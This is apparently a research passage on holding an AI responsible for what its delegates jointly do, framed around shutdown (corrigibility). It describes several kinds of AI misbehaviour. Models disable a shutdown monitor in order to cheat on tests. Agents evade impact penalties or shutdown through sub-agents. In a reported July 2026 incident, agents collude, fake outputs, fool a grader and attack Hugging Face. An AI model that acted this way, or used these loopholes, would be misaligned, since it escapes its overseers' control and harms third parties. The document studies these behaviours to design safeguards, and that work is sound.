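Dictators take advantage of the way others punish them. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, 17% of dictators delegated when receivers could not punish anyone, and 56% delegated when receivers could. Delegating was the most profitable choice, with an expected payoff of 5.93 points, against 4.80 for dividing fairly and 4.73 for dividing unfairly. When 96 participants played ten rounds, the share of dictators who delegated rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and receivers did not learn to punish those who delegated more heavily.

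People may also delegate to avoid feeling responsible. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), however, let people choose whether to delegate and found that those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did. The selfish participants may have preferred to decide for themselves. A creator that can select or design its delegates is more like someone who can keep hiring until an agent suits them.

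Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence about handing tasks to AI in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In one task, participants earned more by reporting higher die rolls. According to a digest by RANEPA (2025), a Russian university, 95% were truthful when they reported their own rolls, but only 12 to 16% were honest in a condition where they delegated the reporting to AI. *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, an earlier version of the research, found that people requested more cheating when they could set a general goal or supply training examples instead of telling the machine what to do. The chief executive who tells a subordinate to win a contract by any means takes advantage of the same vagueness. A charge for foreseeable outcomes would cover that instruction, because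 it doesn't require an explicit order.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that AI systems were often more willing than humans to follow fully dishonest instructions. The systems included Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which date from 2024, so newer ones may comply more or less often.

These results concern what people ask for, so they do not show whether observers would treat an AI delegate like the second player, who received most of the punishment, or like the die, whose use left most of it with the dictator. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) compared people who made a joint decision with another human and people who made one with a machine, and found no difference in how responsible or guilty they felt. But these participants were judging themselves, and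 neither partner had created the other.

### Judgments as evidence for a rule

Friedenberg and Halpern planned to test experimentally how people take the cost of coordination into account. The experiments above do not vary this cost. A direct test could use the earlier example of ten AI systems that might each block a message. Some participants would read that one creator built all ten, and others would read that ten companies built one each and could not communicate. If the group measure describes ordinary judgment, participants who read about the single creator should assign much more blame in total. Participants would need to rate each agent on a separate scale, so that their ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total.

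A result like that could support or undermine the measure as an account of how people judge, but it couldn't establish which measure an AI should have to satisfy. Chockler and Halpern's measure did well in the triangle game, where players could not choose how many teammates they had. A creator can choose how many delegates it has, so it could manipulate the same 1/(*k*+1) that described those ratings. Conversely, receivers took less than a third as many points from a dictator who delegated the unfair choice as from one who made it. That counts against the joint charge as a description of how people judge, but it is also an example of the loophole the charge is meant to close.

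There is still a case for considering ordinary judgments, because people may not accept a rule they find plainly unjust. The receivers' view that a delegate with a free choice deserves some blame is also reasonable, and it is compatible with holding the creator fully responsible. But copying the whole pattern of punishment would teach an AI, as it taught the dictators, that the most profitable way to do something forbidden is to have someone else do it.

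## Charging for delegates within rules that keep an AI open to shutdown

If a rule against resisting shutdown covers only an AI's own acts, the AI may leave the resisting to its delegates. If the rule instead gives the AI the goal of keeping shutdown possible, the AI has a reason to interfere with anyone who might disable the shutdown system, including strangers. Charging the AI for what its delegates jointly bring about, but not for what strangers do, is an attempt at a rule between these two.

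### Statements of the shutdown problem

In 2015, Nate Soares and three colleagues introduced the term *corrigible* for an agent that lets its operators correct it or switch it off. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* lists their five conditions for such an agent:

- It shuts down if someone presses its shutdown button.
- It has no incentive to stop anyone from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
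- It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

More recent statements leave out the condition about building other agents. Thorstad's version, described earlier, adapts one by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which forbids the agent to try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button. Thorstad replaces the button with any request to shut down, limits the conditions to specified circumstances, and lets the agent encourage its own shutdown, which might be desirable if its actions would lead to a catastrophe.

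Both versions forbid an agent from *trying* to prevent shutdown, so a creator may not launch delegates for that purpose. But neither version covers a creator whose delegates crowd out the shutdown request as a side effect, or one that shuts down on request while its delegates continue its work.

The law has a similar gap. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that stopping an AI agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere. Of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume.

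### The charge as a constraint

Under a joint charge, the AI would first rule out every plan whose blameworthiness for a blocked shutdown message exceeds a threshold θ. It would then choose whichever remaining plan best serves its task:

maximise EU(π) subject to *db*(π) ≤ θ

Here *db* is the plan-level degree of blameworthiness, calculated using the probabilities the AI should have had and without counting its own shutdown as a cost. The table shows the effect of a threshold of 0.05.

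| Plan | Blameworthiness | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Launch five redundant delegates, each with a 0.5 chance of blocking the message | 0.969 | No |
| Copy records using delegates that crowd the network | 0.225 | No |
| Copy the same records alone | 0.025 | Yes |
| Launch a bookkeeping delegate whose accounts an outsider might misuse | 0.001 | Yes |
| Do unrelated work while a stranger blocks the message with probability 0.9 | 0 | Yes |
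| Launch a delegate that repairs the line, cutting its chance of failure from 0.10 to 0.02 | 0 | Yes |
| Launch delegates certain to block the message, when outsiders are 96% likely to block it anyway | 0.04 | Yes |
| Launch a delegate to block the message, with a 2% chance of success | 0.02 | Yes |

The creator can still copy the records, but only by the safer method. Copying them alone leaves a 0.05 chance that the message will fail, and leaving them uncopied would lose a further 50% of *N*, so the charge is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025.

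The creator can ignore the stranger only because the judge doesn't count extra precautions as alternatives, as with the damaged cable. If cutting off the stranger's access at a cost of 5% of *N* did count, the blameworthiness of leaving the stranger alone would be 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The creator would then have to interfere, just as it would if its goal were to keep shutdown possible.

The last two plans in the table should not pass. The NESS figure would rule out the plan whose delegates are certain to block the message, because it doesn't fall when outsiders would have been enough to block it. Charging intended outcomes in full would rule out the plan with a 2% chance of success, if the judge could establish the intention.

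The discount for lost value can also let a dangerous plan through. If giving up a plan would lose value equal to 96% of *N*, the plan's charge is only 0.04, even if it is certain to block the message. Designers can limit this by setting *N* to at least twice the value of anything they might ask the AI to do. The discount is then at most half, so any plan that raises the chance of a blocked message by more than 0.10 fails.

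### Risks that add up over time

Suppose a creator launches one delegate a day, each with an independent 0.04 chance of blocking the message. If the judge treats each day's launch as a new plan, every launch passes. But after 50 days, the chance that at least one delegate would block the message is 0.87. Unless the judge also counts earlier launches, the creator can keep adding to this risk while every launch passes.

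Adding up every risk over the creator's lifetime has the opposite problem. If each harmless delegate has an independent 0.001 chance of interfering with the message, the creator can launch 51 of them but must then refuse to launch any more, however useful their work would be.

It would be better to estimate, for each day, the chance that a request sent that day would fail because of the delegates launched so far. Delegates that have finished their work and left nothing behind would no longer count, so the creator could run 51 at a time indefinitely. The threshold has to apply to each day separately, because if it applied to the average, a creator that expected a request on Friday could save its whole allowance for that day.

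The cost discount allows more delegates when their work is valuable. Running 80 at once has a 0.077 chance of blocking a request. If their work is worth 40% of *N* in total, divided equally among them, the charge is 0.077 × 0.6 = 0.046, and the plan passes.

### Removing the reason to resist

Other approaches don't rely on blame. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, changes an AI's goal so that it gains nothing by resisting correction. In Hudson's example, an AI crosses a grid to reach a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way. If its designers penalise it for refusing the request, it detours to press a button that disables such requests. If they reward it for accepting, it tries to trigger requests that nobody would otherwise have made. They could penalise both the refusal and the detour here, but in a more complex environment they couldn't list every way of preventing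 a request.

Hudson's solution first lets the AI freely refuse any update to its goal, so it gains nothing by working to prevent updates. It then rewards each action according to how well the action would serve the original goal if the AI refused updates, even when the AI accepts them. A small bonus for accepting updates makes accepting the better choice. The AI considers only the reward for its current action, so it has no reason to protect its future ability to pursue the goal.

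This also removes the motive for having delegates block a request, without requiring a definition of a delegate. But Hudson notes in a footnote that the method strictly discourages an AI from preventing updates only if doing so has some downside for the AI, and recommends making sure that disrupting the update channel has at least a slight one. That precaution would matter a great deal for an AI that can launch delegates with almost no downside.

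A creator that accepts correction could still build delegates that don't. Hudson calls a goal *recursively corrigible* if it is corrigible and any agents it gives a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. To construct such a goal, Hudson subtracts a penalty for creating any other kind of agent and then applies the same transformation:

*R*ₚ(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − δₚ × 1[*a* is in NRC]

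*R*(*s*, *aᵢ*) = *Q*ₚ(*s*, *a*₀) + δ × 1[*i* = 1]

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* under the original goal, and *Q*ₚ is the value under the penalised goal. NRC is the set of actions that create agents without recursively corrigible goals, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. *a*₀ is the version of an action that refuses updates, and *a*₁ is the version that accepts them. The creator can also refuse updates to its delegates without losing any value, so it has no reason to avoid delegates that accept them.

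The penalty δₚ must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest values of *Q*. Suppose all values lie between 0 and 15. Working alone is worth 10, building a delegate that accepts correction is worth 14, and building one that refuses it is worth 15. With a penalty of 16, the value of building the delegate that refuses correction falls to −1, so the creator builds the one that accepts it.

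In Theorem 3.6, Hudson proves that this method produces a recursively corrigible goal from any goal that doesn't directly value having a particular goal. If an action has the same effects whatever the agent's goal is, the agent also loses no performance before the first request for an update. However, performance here means performance on the penalised goal, so when the creator in the example gives up a delegate worth one point more, that doesn't count as a loss.

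Splitting the work doesn't help a creator under this rule, because each launch of an agent that refuses correction incurs a penalty larger than any possible gain. But Hudson assumes the set NRC is known and leaves a full definition of creating an agent to later work. As a short-term approximation, Hudson suggests including actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That would miss a creator that gives new instructions to a model somebody else trained, or hires an existing agent.

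Even a complete list would miss delegates that each accept correction but together keep a shutdown message from reaching their creator. Hudson acknowledges that an AI may prevent its shutdown as an unintended side effect, and suggests adding methods that encourage cautious actions. The joint charge covers these delegates because it depends on what they do as a group.

Hudson tested the basic transformation on three language models given coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. They disabled the monitor 73% of the time when told to pass the tests and shown how to disable it, and 1% of the time when told to pursue the transformed goal. This is encouraging evidence about an AI's own acts, but the models had no delegates.

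Another way to remove the motive is to make an AI indifferent to how long it runs. Thorstad discusses work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to prefer one course of events to another only when both are the same length. In Thorstad's example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both available coins. The specially trained agent chooses at random between the short and long games, however many coins the long one offers. Thorstad calls the resulting loss of performance a *safety tax* and doubts that it is always worth accepting. The training would give a creator less reason to have delegates keep it running, but the creator might still benefit from delegates that continue its work after it shuts down.

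### Delegates that inherit their creator's values

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) models the creation of delegates as an explicit *spawn* action. An agent has five separate goals, in descending order of weight: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, limiting its impact and doing its task. Each spawned agent must obey shutdown requests, leave the off switch alone and spawn only agents that do the same.

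Nayebi's Theorem 3 limits the probability that an agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. It makes several assumptions:

- Every spawned agent inherits its creator's five goals.
- The game lasts a fixed number of rounds, *T*, and each round counts for γ times as much as the one before.
- The learned goals differ from the intended ones by at most a known amount, and the agent's plan is within a known distance of the best one.
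- The gaps between the weights are larger than a quantity that depends on γ.

The requirement about gaps is much more restrictive than it looks, because it can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Certain gaps must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the combined weight of the goals, and one of those gaps is no larger than α₄, the weight on limiting impact. The weights are in descending order, so the first four add up to more than 4α₄. Therefore 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which gives γ < 1/9. An agent with γ this low gives an event three rounds away less than 1/700 of the weight of an immediate one.

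The upper bound on the probability of failure also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(*T*−1), which multiplies the errors in learning and planning. If γ is below 1/9, this factor exceeds 7,000 over five rounds and 400 million over ten. The theorem therefore provides almost no guarantee for delegates that work for a long time, unless the errors are extremely small.

Nayebi's design is still useful for judging delegation because its goal of keeping the off switch working penalises any predicted change in the chance that the switch will work. Even small changes are penalised, so a creator can't launch many weak delegates and avoid the penalty by keeping their effects below a threshold. But the penalty also applies to improvements, so it would count against a delegate that repaired a faulty switch, which Soares and colleagues wanted corrigible agents to do.

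The design also requires the agent to wait for approval before each action, including launching a delegate, so the human reviewer would need to see the whole plan.

Nayebi's guarantee depends on inheritance. If an attacker can alter a delegate, no algorithm can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. Nayebi proves this by showing that such an algorithm could also determine whether any given program eventually stops, which is impossible. But checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible. A joint charge could use the same limit if it were based on how likely the delegates are to block a message within a fixed period.

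### Sub-agents as part of the world

The factory simulation in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* models sub-agents the same way it models people and falling apples, with a single function that gives the probability of each next state of the world. The main agent earns 2 points for each petrol car built before people press a stop button and loses 2 points for each one built after. The sub-agent that runs its second assembly line can either obey stop signals or ignore them, and neither option takes more resources.

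An agent without correction builds the obedient sub-agent, because a line that couldn't stop would lose it 20 points per step after the button press. But it also lobbies people to press the button later. A first correction makes the agent plan as if nobody will ever press the button, which ends the lobbying but makes the agent indifferent between the two sub-agents. The revised design adds a penalty of 10,000 whenever pressing the button would leave the agent unable to reach a minimum score. This restores the preference for the obedient sub-agent without bringing back the lobbying.

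The method depends on what the score counts. If the sub-agent builds only petrol engines, none of the designs gives the agent an incentive to make it stoppable, because the score after the button press counts only finished cars. The paper relies instead on advanced agents wanting to keep control of their sub-agents in case their plans change. It also suggests that society could make components with built-in stop functions the cheapest to buy. Penalising every unstoppable sub-agent directly would require definitions of "stopped" and "originally created by the agent" with as few loopholes as possible.

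### Limits on an agent's own power

An agent sometimes has reason not to keep control of its sub-agents. Some researchers have proposed penalising an agent for changes in its power. One such method, *attainable utility preservation*, measures power by how well the agent could achieve various other goals. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Stuart Armstrong shows how an agent can evade such a penalty by building a sub-agent that it doesn't fully control.

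The agent programs the sub-agent to do nothing until the sub-agent detects that the agent isn't pursuing the goal used in the measurement. The sub-agent can then act freely within certain restrictions. The method measures the agent's power as if the agent were pursuing that goal, in which case the sub-agent would stay idle. The agent's measured power therefore doesn't change, even though its sub-agent can become very powerful.

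Armstrong's summary, *Subagents and impact measures*, concludes that an agent can use sub-agents to become stronger than the penalty would allow, but not weaker. Sub-agents do less damage to another measure, *relative reachability*, because it aims to prevent side effects by ensuring that the agent can still reach many states of the world. A reply to the summary points out that both measures have the same formal weakness, but that it causes trouble only for the measure that tries to keep power low.

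Armstrong also shows that an agent can evade the penalty without a sub-agent, by restricting its own future actions. For example, suppose a penalty keeps the agent out of an area from which it could easily reach a certain button. If the agent makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can cross the area without gaining the ability to reach the button.

One commenter on Armstrong's post says the loophole exists because the penalty doesn't distinguish sub-agents from humans. The penalty compares what the agent could achieve after acting with what it could have achieved by doing nothing. The commenter suggests that removing this comparison would give the agent an incentive to stop humans from becoming too good at the measured goal. The commenter also asks who is responsible when Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, to show why sub-agents and humans are hard to distinguish. Another participant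 replies that responsibility is a "red herring" in measuring impact, and that simple measures already work in complex environments.

The reply may be right about general limits on impact, which don't depend on who caused an outcome. But a rule about blocked shutdown messages has to treat a creator's delegate differently from a stranger. The joint charge does this without Armstrong's loophole, because it depends on what the delegates are likely to do rather than on what the creator could do itself. However, it protects against less, because a creator could build very powerful delegates without being charged as long as they were unlikely to block the message.

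### Which approaches need to define a delegate

| Approach | What it uses to identify delegates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Joint charge for a blocked message | Nothing, because it compares whole plans | Delegates that keep working after the creator shuts down |
| Hudson's basic transformation | Nothing, because it removes the motive to resist | Delegates that block the message as a side effect |
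| Hudson's recursive transformation | A known set of agent-creating actions | Hired agents, and corrigible delegates that do harm together |
| Nayebi's inherited goals | An explicit spawn action | Agents that the creator hires instead of spawning |
| The factory simulation | Nothing, because sub-agents are part of the world | Sub-agents whose work doesn't affect the score after shutdown |
| A penalty on the agent's own power | Nothing | Powerful sub-agents that the agent doesn't control |

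Blaming an AI for the joint outcome avoids the need to define its delegates only when the forbidden outcome is a lost message. If the rule also requires the delegates to stop when their creator stops, its designers must specify which agents count as delegates. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop a system at every site where someone could halt it. That duty would raise the same problem, because somebody would have to decide which sites belong to the system.

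*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* gives an example of how hard it can be to define what an agent must stop when it is shut down. An agent founds and subsidises a hobby club whose members build petrol engines, which the agent uses in its cars. When people press the stop button, the agent will probably end the subsidy. But it is unclear whether the agent may also disband the club, or must stop the members if they start another one with their own money. The paper suggests using property rights as a boundary, so that stopping would mean minimising physical activity in the parts of the world that the agent owns.

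Under the joint charge, a judge would compare the creator's plan with one that left out founding the club. The creator could therefore be to blame for engines that nobody would otherwise have built. But the constraint would never require the creator to stop the members, because disbanding the club would be a further action, not the omission of one.

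## Computing and tracing the charge in working systems of agents

The examples so far came with every number the judge needed. In a working system, the judge has to find out who launched whom, what instructions each delegate received, and what would have happened if the creator had acted differently. Logs may record the launches and the instructions, but not what would have happened, so the judge has to calculate that from a model of the agents or rerun the agents under changed conditions.

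### How hard the calculations are

Computer scientists rank problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input. A polynomial-time problem is usually manageable. For a problem in NP, a proposed solution is quick to check but may be slow to find. A problem in #P is to count such solutions. The class Σ₂ is one level above NP, and Π₂ contains the Σ₂ questions with their yes and no answers swapped. A problem in D₂ combines a question from Σ₂ with one from Π₂.

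The table's results for game trees come from Baier and colleagues. Its results for causal models come from *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014), which compares two versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause.

| Question | Input | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is this group responsible? | Game tree | Polynomial time |
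| Does this agent have a share above 0? | Game tree | In NP |
| How large is this agent's share? | Game tree | In #P |
| Is this event a cause, under the 2001 definition? | Causal model | NP-complete if every variable has two values, otherwise Σ₂-complete |
| Is this event a cause, under the 2005 definition? | Causal model | Σ₂-complete |
| Is this set of events a cause, under the 2005 definition? | Causal model | D₂-complete |

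Computing Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is at least as hard, since the degree also reveals whether the action is a cause.

To test a group, Baier and colleagues merge its members into one player with their pooled knowledge, and merge everyone else into an opponent. They then solve the resulting two-player game, which also gives the highest probability with which the group could have avoided the outcome whatever the others did. To check that the group is minimal, they repeat the test with each member removed in turn. A judge who has already decided who belongs to the creator's group can skip those repetitions and solve one game. Calculating exact Shapley shares for a creator and 30 delegates could require valuing about 2.1 billion groups.

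This is a practical argument for charging the group as a whole, but it has limits. The simple arrangements considered earlier have short formulas for the shares, such as *n*/(*n*+1) for a creator with redundant delegates. For less regular arrangements, the judge can estimate the shares by sampling random orders of arrival. However, a creator that designs its own delegates could still choose an arrangement with no short formula, and very small shares take many samples to estimate accurately.

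The comparison in the table also makes computation on game trees look easier than it is. Polynomial time here means polynomial in the size of the tree, which lists every possible course of events. If 30 delegates each decide whether to act, the tree has over a billion end points, while a causal model of the same situation needs only 31 equations. If the model were converted into a tree, most of the difficulty would lie in writing out the tree.

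If the judge can run the plan in simulation, it's possible to estimate plan-level blameworthiness without a tree. With 10,000 runs of the creator's plan and 10,000 of an alternative, the standard error of the difference in probability is at most about 0.007. Fewer runs may be enough if the creator's plan only has to keep the probability of a blocked message below 0.05. If none of 60 independent runs ends with a blocked message, the judge can be 95% confident that the true probability is below that limit. Adding delegates makes each run take longer but doesn't increase the number of runs needed.

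Choosing the alternatives is harder. A judge who considers every way of leaving out some of 30 launches again faces about a billion plans. If each launch can only make the outcome more likely, leaving them all out gives the lowest probability, so the judge needs only one comparison for that part of the formula. The judge must look more closely at plans that mix harmful launches with helpful actions, like the plan that repaired a cable and then blocked the message.

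### Searching a long record for causes

When agents act many times in turn, the number of possible changes to the record grows very quickly. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) gives a method for finding causes within a fixed limit on computation. The method uses the definition of a cause that Triantafyllou and colleagues designed for the assassin with two chances, and scores each agent by the fraction *m*/*k*.

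The method builds a set of changes one at a time. For each change, it picks a moment, an agent that acted at that moment and a different action for that agent. It then either adds another change or stops and simulates the result. The search is guided by each agent's score in turn and returns more often to branches that have produced high scores. Once the method finds a set of changes that reverses the outcome, it ignores larger sets containing those changes, because only minimal sets count as causes.

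Triantafyllou and Radanovic tested this method on three card games, each between two teams of two players. For each version of the rules, they ran it ten times on each of 50 lost games. In Euchre with ten cards per player, it always found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps, while an exhaustive search of a single game could take more than 10 billion. For Spades with ten cards, the figures were 350,000 and 6.2 billion. Some runs missed the target only in the largest version of the third game, Goofspiel, where 96% reached it.

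These savings are large, but the search in the tests considered at most four changed actions at a time, which matters for creators. If a creator separately launches five redundant delegates that never fail, saving the message means changing all five launches, so the search finds no cause and gives the creator a score of 0. A creator that knew the limit could avoid blame by launching one extra delegate. Treating the whole plan as a single choice removes this gap.

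Most of the tests also assumed the judge knew every chance event that had influenced the game. When the judge had to infer those events, the method sampled ten possible versions of them and averaged the results. The largest error in any agent's score was then at most 0.25 in more than 75% of runs. Triantafyllou and Radanovic point out that even unlimited computing power can't remove this error if the record contains too little information about the chance events. An error of 0.25 would make a limit of 0.05 meaningless. Plan-level blameworthiness averages over chance from the start, so this problem affects it less.

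### Recording who launched whom

Every method depends on a record that connects delegates to their creator. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such a record must contain. In its example, agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third-party tool that retrieves sensitive data. The log names B as the agent that made the request but omits A, so someone reading it cannot trace the request back past B.

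They propose two measures of this kind of gap. *Attribution completeness* is the fraction of actions for which the record contains the full chain of responsibility, from the original user to the tool or service that acted. *Attribution chain depth* is the average length of the chains an auditor can recover. Completeness is one of the conditions a system must meet to count as auditable, while depth is only a diagnostic.

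Completeness and average recovered depth can both look good even when a creator has hidden its part. Suppose a system takes 100 actions. In 95 of them, an agent acts directly for a user, and the log records that one link. Delegates at the end of four-link chains take the other five, and the log records only the last link of each chain. Completeness is 0.95, and the average recovered depth is 1, compared with a true average of 1.15. But if those five delegates blocked the shutdown message, the judge can't connect any of them to the creator. For a charge, it would be better to calculate completeness only over the actions that contributed to the outcome, which here gives 0.

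Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on information that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can decide from the record whether an agent obeyed the rule, no matter how many events the record lists. Checking a rule about creators would require a record of at least who launched each delegate, what instructions the delegate received, and what evidence the creator had at the time about the delegate's behaviour. Someone must decide before launch to store this information.

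Recording actions as they happen seems to add little delay. Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and signs a record of it, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. However, Nian and colleagues acknowledge that its records identify the immediate actor and the session but not the whole chain of delegation. They list full-chain recording as an open problem, partly because different agent frameworks would have to exchange this information without a shared format. The evidence comes from tools they built themselves, and they have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

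Sometimes the judge has only the agents' final output. Another of the researchers' tools hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned about 82% to 87% of the text fragments to the right agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, it still identified the agent in 21% to 24% of cases, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The tool can reveal which delegate wrote a passage but not who told the delegate to write it, because it doesn't reconstruct how the agents communicated.

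A creator may also alter the record. Nian and colleagues grade protection against this from 0, where anyone can change an entry unnoticed, to 3, where digital signatures let an outside party verify the entries. A creator shouldn't hold the only copy of a record that might be used to charge it, or the only key that signs that record.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* defines delegation as transferring authority, responsibility and accountability as well as dividing a task. Under a joint charge, however, the creator could pass on authority but would itself remain accountable for the result.

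The same paper borrows the idea of a *zone of indifference* from research on human organisations, meaning the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without considering whether they are acceptable. If every agent in a long chain has a wide zone, a harmful instruction can pass down the whole chain unchallenged. The paper recommends building agents that challenge an instruction, or ask a human, when the context makes it ambiguous. Recorded challenges would also help a judge. If delegates objected to a plan and their creator then launched replacements that didn't, the creator could hardly claim that it had no warning.

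### Naming the agent at fault

Researchers have begun to test whether software can read the record of a failed task and name the agent that caused the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) scores methods on two measures. *Agent-level accuracy* is the proportion of records for which a method names the same agent as the benchmark's label, and *step-level accuracy* is the proportion for which it names the decisive step. A more lenient version of step-level accuracy accepts answers within a fixed number of steps of the decisive one.

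*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives recent results on Who&When, a benchmark divided into hand-crafted and algorithm-generated systems. Its method, EMFA, traces how errors spread from one step to later ones, and found the right step more often than any rival on both parts. All the methods were much worse at finding the step than the agent. For one variant, in which a language model screened the record directly, the scores were:

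| Part of the benchmark | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-crafted systems | 53% | 19% |
| Algorithm-generated systems | 42% | 29% |

At this level of accuracy, charging individual delegates would often mean charging the wrong one. A group charge would still be correct despite many of these mistakes. Suppose a system contains a creator, its nine delegates and one outsider, and a method identifies the right agent 53% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other ten. If a delegate caused the failure, the method picks someone in the creator's group 95% of the time. But if the outsider caused it, the method still picks someone in that group 47% of the time. A judge who charges groups can put less effort into telling delegates apart and should put more into telling delegates from outsiders.

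The benchmarks also assume that one agent is responsible for each outcome, which may not be true. Each record in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* has one responsible agent and one decisive step, but if five redundant delegates block a message, any such label would be arbitrary. If the labelers looked for the agent that made a mistake, a method could also agree with every label and never name a creator, because the creator's delegates may have done exactly what it wanted.

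*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) partly addresses this problem. Its benchmark keeps several experts' judgments of the same failure, along with their reasons, and its scoring of methods allows for ambiguity. This is closer to what someone judging delegation needs, but a list of faulty steps still doesn't show whose plan they belonged to.

### The July 2026 incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case far larger than any benchmark. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity exercises, intending each agent to work alone. Many of the exercises were impossible under the rules. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Much of their joint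 work aimed to fool the program they thought would grade them. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI started each agent as a separate run, so no agent had launched any of the others. Even a complete log of launches, with every agent one link away from OpenAI, could therefore have contained nothing about how the attack came about. Nian and colleagues say that, for joint behaviour like this, an auditor needs the network of interactions instead of a chain.

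The investigators had to rebuild that network from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant traffic. But most transcripts lacked some activity, and at least 7% contained outputs that agents had deliberately faked, though every fake the investigators found was a small and obvious test. One agent also accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began signing messages, but only 429 of roughly 63,000 messages were signed by the end of the period.

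METR also had far too much material for people to read, so it spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits on AI analysts. These made errors that the investigators sometimes missed for a while. The analysts were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had slanted their reports. Anyone judging an AI for what its delegates did together would face the same difficulty whenever there is too much evidence for humans to check.

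**Charging each act.** If each act were judged separately, most of the 700 participants would have very little responsibility. If their contributions had been interchangeable, each agent's degree of responsibility would have been below 0.01 unless the attack needed more than 600 of them. But a few agents made the discoveries that let the others in, and their acts would score higher if nobody else was close to the same discovery. The attack would have gone ahead without any one of the other agents.

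Considering the agents' motives doesn't fix the act-by-act test. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators, the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the grading program worked in order to trick it. For agents with that motive, the attack was an intended means. But an agent that knew its help was unnecessary would still pass the test, as a redundant delegate does.

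**Charging the group.** The participants could have agreed to stay out of the attack, and Friedenberg and Halpern's measure depends on how hard that agreement would have been to reach. The agents had no agreed way to communicate when OpenAI launched them, so it would have been very hard. By the time of the attack, they had a shared message board and conventions for putting work on hold or vetoing it. One agent announced a countdown and waited for objections before replacing a teammate's missing file. But the conventions didn't always work. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead.

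If agreeing to stay out would have cost 5% of *N*, and the attack was otherwise certain, the group's blameworthiness would be 0.95. This assumes that the judge doesn't count a lost chance to cheat as a cost. Dividing the figure equally among 700 agents would give each about 0.0014, which brings back the problem of tiny shares. Leaving it undivided would charge an agent that joined briefly as much as one that led the attack. The group charge is therefore useful for establishing that the agents were collectively to blame, but it can't separate leaders from followers on its own.

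One agent acted much like a creator, although it launched no other agents. It organised much of the work on deceiving the grader and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to it. The sample is small, so the true proportion could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

An agent can receive an assignment without depending on it. Other agents were already pursuing many of the same projects, and this organiser was not one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. To find its plan-level charge for the attack, a judge would have to estimate what the others would have done without its messages. Rerunning the agents might have helped, but OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, and neither METR nor OpenAI's researchers could query it. The charge can't be calculated from the published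 evidence, even though the messages survive.

The agent that set up the main message board is another candidate. It set up the board to ask for ideas about an impossible exercise, so it had little reason to expect an attack on another company. A different board had been in use for about five hours, so the agents might have found each other anyway. The agent would have a low charge if it were judged only on opening the board. But it later asked the others whether anyone had credentials for Hugging Face, and METR believes this request started the search that led to the attack. Someone judging the agent's whole plan would also count that request and ask how likely the attack was once the agent had made it.

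OpenAI's decision to launch the agents is the only plan on which all of their conduct depended. The blameworthiness formula applies to companies as well as AIs, and the natural alternative to compare with this decision is running the same exercises in a system that kept the agents apart. The main issue is what OpenAI should have expected. METR relays OpenAI's own account that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. In late June, agents gained administrator access to the software store they were communicating through. OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked on the vulnerability, switched to a fresh copy of the store and allowed experiments to resume on July 7.

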